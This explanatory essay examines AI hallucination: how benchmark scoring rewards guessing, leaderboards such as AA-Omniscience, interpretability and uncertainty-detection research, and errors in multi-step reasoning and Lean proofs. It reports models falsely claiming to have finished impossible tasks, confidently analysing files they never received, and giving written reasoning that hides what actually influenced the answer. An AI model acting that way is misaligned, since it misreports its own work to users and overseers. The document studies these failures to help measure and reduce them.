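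Kalai and colleagues also report that under an open rubric with a penalty of zero, the remedy raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51. But they had to change the remedy for this condition. The model was instructed never to abstain, so when its two answers disagreed, it picked the better one. The small gain therefore came from making a second attempt and had nothing to do with abstaining.

The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by declining all 4,326 questions. An open rubric makes abstaining the better choice when an answer is likely to be wrong, but a model must still be able to identify those cases.

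### What the experiment leaves open

The main limit, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. A deployer could address this by stating a threshold in the standing instructions that come before every conversation, but the experiment doesn't test that. The deployer would also have to choose one threshold for everything from acronyms to drug doses.

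For this reason, Kalai and colleagues see some value in tests that don't state the rule. These are closer to ordinary use, and with suitable scoring they could show whether a model judges the stakes for itself. But it is hard to decide how much worse one mistake is than another. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't quantify the differences.

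Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is also crude, because it leaves no category for a hedged answer. "I would guess 1837, but check" is more useful than silence and less misleading than a flat "1837". The experiment wasn't a fair contest between the four companies, since it used default settings and made no allowance for cost. It shows which choice a scoring rule would favour, but running SimpleQA can't settle whether developers would train more cautious models if the leaderboards changed, because that depends on how companies behave.

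### A leaderboard that subtracts for errors

Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, put the idea into practice in November 2025 with a benchmark that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2025 version of the guessing argument as a reason for building the benchmark. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt asks them to be clear if they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This is a half-open rubric, because models are told that a wrong answer is worse than admitting they don't know, but not how much worse.

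A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these groups, in that order, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

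The net score runs from −100 to 100 and applies the $L = 1$ rule again, with a threshold of 50%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score zero and rank fourth out of the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. They suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point.

The launch results also show that models with the same accuracy can have different error rates. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

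### How to read a hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, reportedly answered 61.6% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 49.8%. That rate means it gave wrong answers to 49.8% of the remaining 38.4% of questions, or 19.1% of all questions. If we ignore partly correct answers, it attempted about 81% of the questions and got a little under a quarter of those wrong, not half. Its net score is 61.6 − 19.1, or 42.5, close to the 44 and 43 that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 for two of Astra's settings.

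The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could already answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The page highlights the leaders on each measure separately, but the formulas make it possible to work out most of the missing numbers, which are marked "about" or "at most" here:

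| | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | at most 49% | at most 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the board. But when it doesn't get the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, so it is wrong somewhat more often than Astra. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but makes less than a quarter as many errors. Argon is even more cautious and has the lowest hallucination rate. But because it isn't among the top three on net score, its accuracy can't be much above 48%, and it must leave at least about 45% of the questions without a full answer.

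A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. In September, before the revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A model that knows very little can get a rate like that by declining to answer nearly every question. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, shows both the benefit and the drawback of abstaining. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions, against 58.7% for Gemma. (This rate is a share of all questions, so it can't be compared with the one above.) However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions on the same test, often enough to try a user's patience. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that abstains should at least point the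 user to a reliable source.

Models have clearly improved on this test, with the best score rising from 4.8 to 54 in eleven months. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since the questions have changed and Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, but dropping easy questions should have lowered scores. The error rates don't carry over to everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and the models have no search engine, while most people ask easier questions and many chatbots can look up answers.

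### Whether the scoring has changed

Leaderboards have changed slightly since the 2025 paper. When AA-Omniscience came out, it wasn't part of the Intelligence Index, the overall ranking Artificial Analysis is best known for. By June 2026, accuracy on the test made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination made up 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version raises these weights to 10% and 5%.

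That part of the index no longer rewards guessing. For a model with Carbon's results, one more wrong answer lowers the score about 1.4 times as much as one more right answer raises it, so the model should answer only when it is at least 58% confident. But most of the rest of the index measures success at tasks and gives no extra credit for an honest refusal. The index still scores a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, on correct answers alone.

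In a newer legal benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs outside the index, models draft documents such as memos and deposition summaries. A task scores zero if the draft contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. But a task that the model abandons as impossible also scores zero, so $L$ in the formula is still zero. A model that is unsure of the facts therefore loses nothing on the headline score by drafting the memo anyway. Artificial Analysis publishes the number of hallucinations per task separately.

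Some developers publish more than accuracy scores. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, which Kalai and colleagues use as their example, and OpenAI published abstention and error rates alongside accuracy for GPT-5. But the announcements that most people see still lead with success rates. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra highlights 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. Accuracy conceals little when scores are that high, because there are hardly any wrong answers to penalise. It conceals much more on a test like AA-Omniscience, where a leading model still gets a fifth of the questions wrong.

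### What evaluators answer for

Anyone who chooses a scoring rule also chooses $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer. Plain accuracy sets it to zero, so an evaluator who publishes only accuracy should be able to explain why giving a wrong answer is no worse for the user than saying "I don't know".

Benchmarks sometimes have a good reason to reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new software. If a program crashes the first time someone runs it, they lose a few minutes. This seems right for obvious errors, and it is a fair objection to the demand by Kalai and colleagues that all the main benchmarks should reward expressions of uncertainty. But it doesn't excuse every coding test, since the 17 models that confidently fabricated code for impossible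 requests made errors that a user might not notice for some time. It is also hard to see a good reason to reward guessing on questions of fact, where a user can't tell from the answer alone that, say, a birthday is wrong.

SimpleQA's designers suggested a score with a penalty for wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues note that companies often quote plain accuracy on the test as a headline figure anyway, citing Google's launch of Gemini 3. A company that does this has chosen the scoring rule and should defend it, rather than leaving that to the test's designers. In Duff's terms, evaluators are answerable for their scoring but hardly liable for any particular false answer, because a developer decided to train towards the score and could have decided otherwise. A developer therefore can't excuse false answers by saying that benchmarks reward guessing, especially if its own specification ranks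 a wrong answer below no answer.

Evaluators should at least publish the share of wrong answers next to the share of right ones, which takes no extra work and lets readers decide how heavily to penalize errors. On the current figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice for people who lose less than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, such as a quiz player looking for ideas. Gemini 4 Carbon is better for people who lose more than that.

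## What a model can tell about its own uncertainty

Penalizing wrong answers helps only if a model can distinguish the answers it is likely to get wrong from those it is likely to get right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though the question told it to answer only if it knew. The model may have had no internal signal that it didn't know the date, or it may have had one that didn't affect its reply. The second problem would be easier to fix, so the developer would have less excuse for it.

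### Familiar names and the default refusal

As a model processes text, its successive layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are patterns that go with a recognisable property of the text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that show whether a model can recall facts about a named person or thing. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once.

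Researchers asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, some of the models' internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men" activated the feature that best identified known names, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the one that best identified unknown names.

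To test whether these features influence the answer or merely accompany unknown names, Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength, a technique called steering, while the chat version of the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly every time, and removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from the base model, which suggests that pretraining produced a signal of unfamiliarity and post-training linked refusals to it.

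Researchers who traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found a similar arrangement, in which features that promote "I can't answer" are active by default whenever the model replies to a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the default and the model replies "Basketball". The name "Michael Batkin", which sounds made up, doesn't activate the familiarity features, so the model declines. When the researchers switched those features on artificially, the model named a sport for Batkin, seemingly at random.

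A half-familiar name can have the same effect without any intervention by researchers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. His name weakly activated the familiarity features, which was enough to prevent a refusal even though the model had no suitable title. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

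This could help explain invented references, which the one-off bound does not, because an author's name may be familiar to the model when the title isn't. But the account rests on a single traced example and has gaps. The researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activity to change the answers, and boosting the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

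### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both familiarity and factual knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka read the activations before the model began its answer and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell famous names from invented ones.

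The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier correctly ranks two items picked at random, one from each group. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Simpler statistics that need no training also separated famous names from obscure but real ones almost perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

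However, a model could recognise an athlete without reliably giving correct facts about them. The familiarity signal was already near its ceiling in the smallest model, yet that model didn't give five correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model did so for 19. Under a more lenient marking scheme, the numbers were 6 and 33. Telling right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, but the results varied a good deal between models and marking schemes.

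The signal also had almost no effect on what the models wrote. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, only two were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds of the answers concerned obscure or invented people. The study is a single-author preprint that tested small models from one family and used language models to mark the answers. Still, it is a clear case of models making up careers for people despite containing the information that the names are unfamiliar.

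### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach ignores the activations and looks at whether the model's answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to one question, group them by meaning and measure the spread. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the simplest version of the measure is

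$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

One of their examples asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a protein variant called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says G12D. If ten samples give G12C six times, G12D three times and some other variant once, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten agreed, it would be zero, and if all ten differed, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different phrasings of the correct answer would also score 2.30, even though the model gave the same answer every time.

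Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions covering trivia, biomedicine, school mathematics and other subjects. They withheld the reference passages so that the models would make more mistakes. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over the exact wording scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. In a separate test, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared fresh answers with the original claim. The method again did better than asking the model directly.

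With an AUROC of 0.79, the method still ranks a wrong answer as safer than a right one about a fifth of the time. Some of these mistakes come from how it groups answers. When one model answered "1998" and "1 October 1998" to a question about the launch of a television service, the method counted the two answers as disagreeing. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object that the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. They let an answer belong partly to several groups and report more stable results on short questions.

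The main practical advantage of semantic entropy is that it needs only the model's answers. A deployer who rents a model from another company can use the method, but has to generate ten extra answers and compare them.

### Reading doubt from the activations

A probe takes less compute to run because it needs only one pass through the model. But someone has to train it on questions with known answers, and it may not work on other kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict whether an answer would be right. Its average AUROC was 0.69, and it did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in a Gemma chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements that, for example, the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

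*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models answer even when such signals are present. The researchers gave ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. Before each model produced its first token, the researchers compared the scores of the likeliest token for starting an answer and the likeliest token for starting an abstention. The model went on to do whichever scored higher 97.6% of the time.

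The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore leaned towards abstaining when they should have, but often not strongly enough to do it. They still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions, and the worst model answered 41%. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

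A classifier trained on these components reached an AUROC of 0.86. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.42 and 0.60, depending on the model, which is close to chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that replies "I can't tell" ten times to an unanswerable question has an entropy of zero, even though that is the right reply. The classifier also had labelled examples to learn from. It still worked on two new sets of questions, where it beat the models' own decisions by about seven percentage points. But the study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, such as a wrong birthday.

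### Errors without any sign of doubt

Sampling can only reveal answers that vary. As Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, put it, a consistently wrong model is invisible to these detectors. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it may repeat it ten times out of ten. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only "confabulations", by which they mean wrong answers that change with the random seed. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the word for nearly the opposite.)

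Models can also be confidently wrong about things they usually get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then put the same questions in two new settings, one where a child asks for help with a school project and one where two students are taking a test. For the questions the model now got wrong, they measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

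Of the errors on questions the model could answer, between 10% and 40% were above the threshold, so a detector would have passed them as safe. Post-training made the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the child's version, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The errors weren't just noise, since Llama's confident errors on one set of questions overlapped by 27% between the two settings, compared with less than 4% for errors picked at random.

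The Alice and Bob version includes the advice that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so some wrong answers are to be expected there. But the child's version contains no such advice and also produced confident errors. The model is right under the original wording, so rewording a question, rather than repeating it, should expose some of these errors. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rewording as an extension of their method. Rewording won't help with a misconception that the model repeats under every wording, which only an outside source can correct.

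### Questions about missing images

A model should sometimes be able to tell from the request itself that information is missing. OpenAI reportedly tested this by deleting the images from prompts that asked about them. Its reasoning model o3, released in 2025, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5, released later that year, did so 9% of the time, according to *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*. Both figures come second-hand from this essay, which Hetzscholdt published and which names Claude as its author.

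The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that later models are honest about everything they couldn't do. The same essay reports that, in an outside test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Because that task is different, the result doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would also do worse with missing images.

A failed upload or a scanned page without readable text can leave a model with nothing to read and no error message. The deployer can prevent many of the resulting errors without retraining the model, by checking what arrived and telling the user. A deployer who doesn't tell the user that a file is missing is therefore responsible for that failure, even if the developer is responsible for a model that describes the file anyway.

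### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know" during post-training, but they first have to find out which questions it can't answer. When Google trained Gemma 2, it included examples that encourage refusals and, as Ferrando and colleagues note, reported better results on factuality tests.

Abstaining lost GPT-5-mini few correct answers on SimpleQA, since it would probably have got only about one in eleven of its declined questions right. But SimpleQA is a hard test, and a model loses more correct answers by abstaining when it could have answered most of the questions. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, moderately boosting the components that favour abstaining reduced ten models' false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The intervention changed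 the models' activations, not their training, but training that only makes a model more cautious could have the same trade-off.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer and on how many of the questions people ask are unanswerable. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the extra caution would, at these rates, prevent about 10 false answers and cause about 86 needless abstentions. Even boosting the components a thousandfold didn't eliminate the false answers.

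Better detection can reduce both needless abstentions and false answers. When the classifier decided whether to answer, needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the share of correct decisions rose from about 69% to 81%. If half the questions were unanswerable, these figures imply that false answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Most of the gain therefore came from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined.

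*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains on unfamiliar names will refuse more often when people ask about little-known ones. Someone researching a village mayor will get fewer answers than someone researching a president, and the model could have answered some of the refused questions correctly. The same preprint reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on the model still abstaining in other people's products.

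## Errors in multi-step reasoning

A long calculation can go wrong at a single step even when every fact in it is familiar to the model, so abstaining on unfamiliar names doesn't help. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $n$ right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, that probability is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. To get 20 steps in a row right 99% of the time, the model could average only about one error per 2,000 steps.

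The steps in a real chain of reasoning aren't independent. Suppose a model makes an average of one error per 100 steps in 20-step chains, but all its errors fall in one chain out of every 100, because that problem depends on a method the model gets wrong throughout. Then 99 chains in 100 contain no errors, compared with about 82 if the errors were independent. A model may also go back and fix a mistake, which the formula for independent steps doesn't allow for. One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless chain, since the chain already contains an error, but it makes it harder for the model to recover and reach the right answer.

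### Building on a mistake

Zhang, Press and colleagues showed this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a large number is prime. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then gave reasons for that answer. After wrongly denying that a number was prime, for example, a model would list factors that don't divide it. When the researchers presented such claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so the models were often justifying their answers with claims they could recognise as false. They made far fewer errors when asked to work through the steps before answering, which today's reasoning models do by default.

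*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolated the effect of earlier errors. Models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns, and were given all the information they needed. The researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and scored each new addition on its own, so that models weren't penalized for inheriting a wrong total. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. The benchmark HalluHard shows that errors also carry over between turns in more ordinary conversations.

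### Rereading and outside checks

A model can become less accurate when it is told to check its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-4 at first answered 95.5% of 200 school mathematics problems correctly. When told to review its answers and correct any problems, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, and its accuracy fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after a second.

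Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction with this method. Accuracy can't fall because the model never revises a right answer, and on a multiple-choice test even replacing the wrong answers with random guesses would raise it. The method also requires a correct answer key, which mathematics tests don't always have, and users who had one wouldn't need the model.

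Training can improve a model's ability to correct its own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that when Gemini 1.5 Flash revised its answers to mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. After they rewarded the model for correct second attempts, its first attempts scored 60.0% and its second attempts 64.4%. The claim in the title of the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* therefore no longer holds as a general rule, although the training relied on known answers.

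A check from outside the model is more dependable because it doesn't share the model's misunderstandings. For example, tests can reveal a faulty program, and a calculator can reveal a wrong sum. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, proposes the same remedy for research mathematics, where a model writes its proof in a formal language and a computer checks it.

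### More reasoning, more false claims

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than their predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The last column below is calculated by assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
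| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right and more wrong ones. Consistent with this, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 is better on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result partly to its size, since smaller models know less.

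OpenAI also said it needed more research to understand the cause. Transluce, a research group that tested o3 before its release, suggested that training which rewards only correct final answers doesn't reward a model for indicating that it can't solve a problem. Transluce also pointed out that o3 lost access to its earlier reasoning in later turns of a conversation, so if a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to reconstruct the method and might invent one.

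The rise didn't continue with every later reasoning model. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, gave many fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mainly because it declined far more questions. An experimental OpenAI model likewise gave no answer to the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Scientific American described this as a major step in addressing hallucination. A model can reason before answering without becoming less truthful, though reasoning doesn't by itself make it abstain.

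### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The working that a reasoning model shows can leave out something that influenced its answer, although a user might reasonably treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left out the hint, so users can't take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

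"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku did arithmetic and how it explained its work. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

A mathematician can check each line of a proof without knowing how the model found it, but someone reviewing a model's medical opinion also needs to know what influenced it, such as a guess in the referral letter. If the model followed that guess but left it out of its explanation, the explanation will mislead the reviewer even if every step is sensible and every sentence is true. The hint experiment used artificial prompts and models from early 2025, so its percentages don't apply to current systems, but it does show that plausible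 working isn't enough to establish where an answer came from.

### Easy questions, every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released on 24 November, tests whether models get easy questions right every time. For one question, models must count how many of the coffee mugs shown in front have no steam rising from them. For another, they must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each built around one seed question. Models answer in a single turn, without outside tools.

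The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all the related questions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, as with a chain of steps, because four independent answers at 97% each would all be right only 89% of the time. Weaker models fell much further, one of them to 18.6%.

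In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. He concludes that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong, but the figure is for families of questions, and a model fails a family if it gets any part of it wrong.

For each seed question, at least one of five models had to fail at least once in four attempts, and reviewers had to find such a failure absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often a chatbot gets an ordinary easy question wrong. They do show that a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the model will answer a similar one correctly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. If a model has miscounted the mugs, careful reasoning from that count will still give the wrong answer.

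Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with recent successes in research mathematics, including OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The failures and successes are compatible because a research problem needs only one good proof, however many attempts fail first. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. A model that failed nine problems in ten could still produce that many results, but it would score close to zero on an exam that requires success every time.

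### Hundreds of proofs and a computer check

OpenAI published that collection on 6 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

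In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no added axioms, the theorem as written in the code is proved. A long proof is as reliable as a short one because the program checks every step equally strictly.

But Lean can't check whether the code states the intended theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. Let $n$ be the least natural number for which $x_1 + x_2 = n$ has no solution in natural numbers, and let $r = 1/(n+1)$. No such $n$ exists, since $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution, so $r$ is undefined. In Lean, however, the standard function for "the least member of a set" returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets $n = 0$ and $r = 1$, and Lean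 accepts a proof that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. Every step is valid, but the proof is about $r = 1$ instead of the undefined $r$ in the text.

A Lean proof also does not show that the English proof it is meant to translate is correct. The same researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The argument factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to put this argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the original argument was sound.

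Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. To bound one quantity, the paper uses four more derivatives of a function than the bound covers. The corresponding Lean result needs five more, so it is weaker. For another bound, the Lean code reaches a different result by a different method. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

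The mismatch arises because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it follows the paper. A model that keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it will therefore stop at any valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate faithfully in every case, but their theorem, like the one by Xu and colleagues, covers extreme cases and doesn't show how often ordinary translations go wrong.

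### Who checks the rest

People still have to compare the formal statement with the intended theorem, check the written argument, and decide whether the result is new or interesting. More than half of the main results have no Lean proof, so people also have to check the logic of those.

Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The three were withdrawn because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Soon after the release, the mathematician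 Andrew Sutherland said he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts haven't checked the whole collection, so three withdrawals out of 722 papers can't serve as an error rate.

Checking is slow, partly because some of the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician who tried to follow a paper on a favourite problem said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out. OpenAI's formal proofs have a related fault. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that 40% of them were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven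 relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong. OpenAI formalised the proofs for a smaller set of results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. But it describes the October manuscripts as "raw research data" and warns that those without a Lean proof may have flaws.

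The warning is honest, and OpenAI has promised to publish corrections and keep the earlier versions available. But the company chose which results to release, and it can't pass on responsibility for that choice by calling the results data. Mathematicians who never agreed to act as referees now do much of the work of finding the errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have spared them some of that work.

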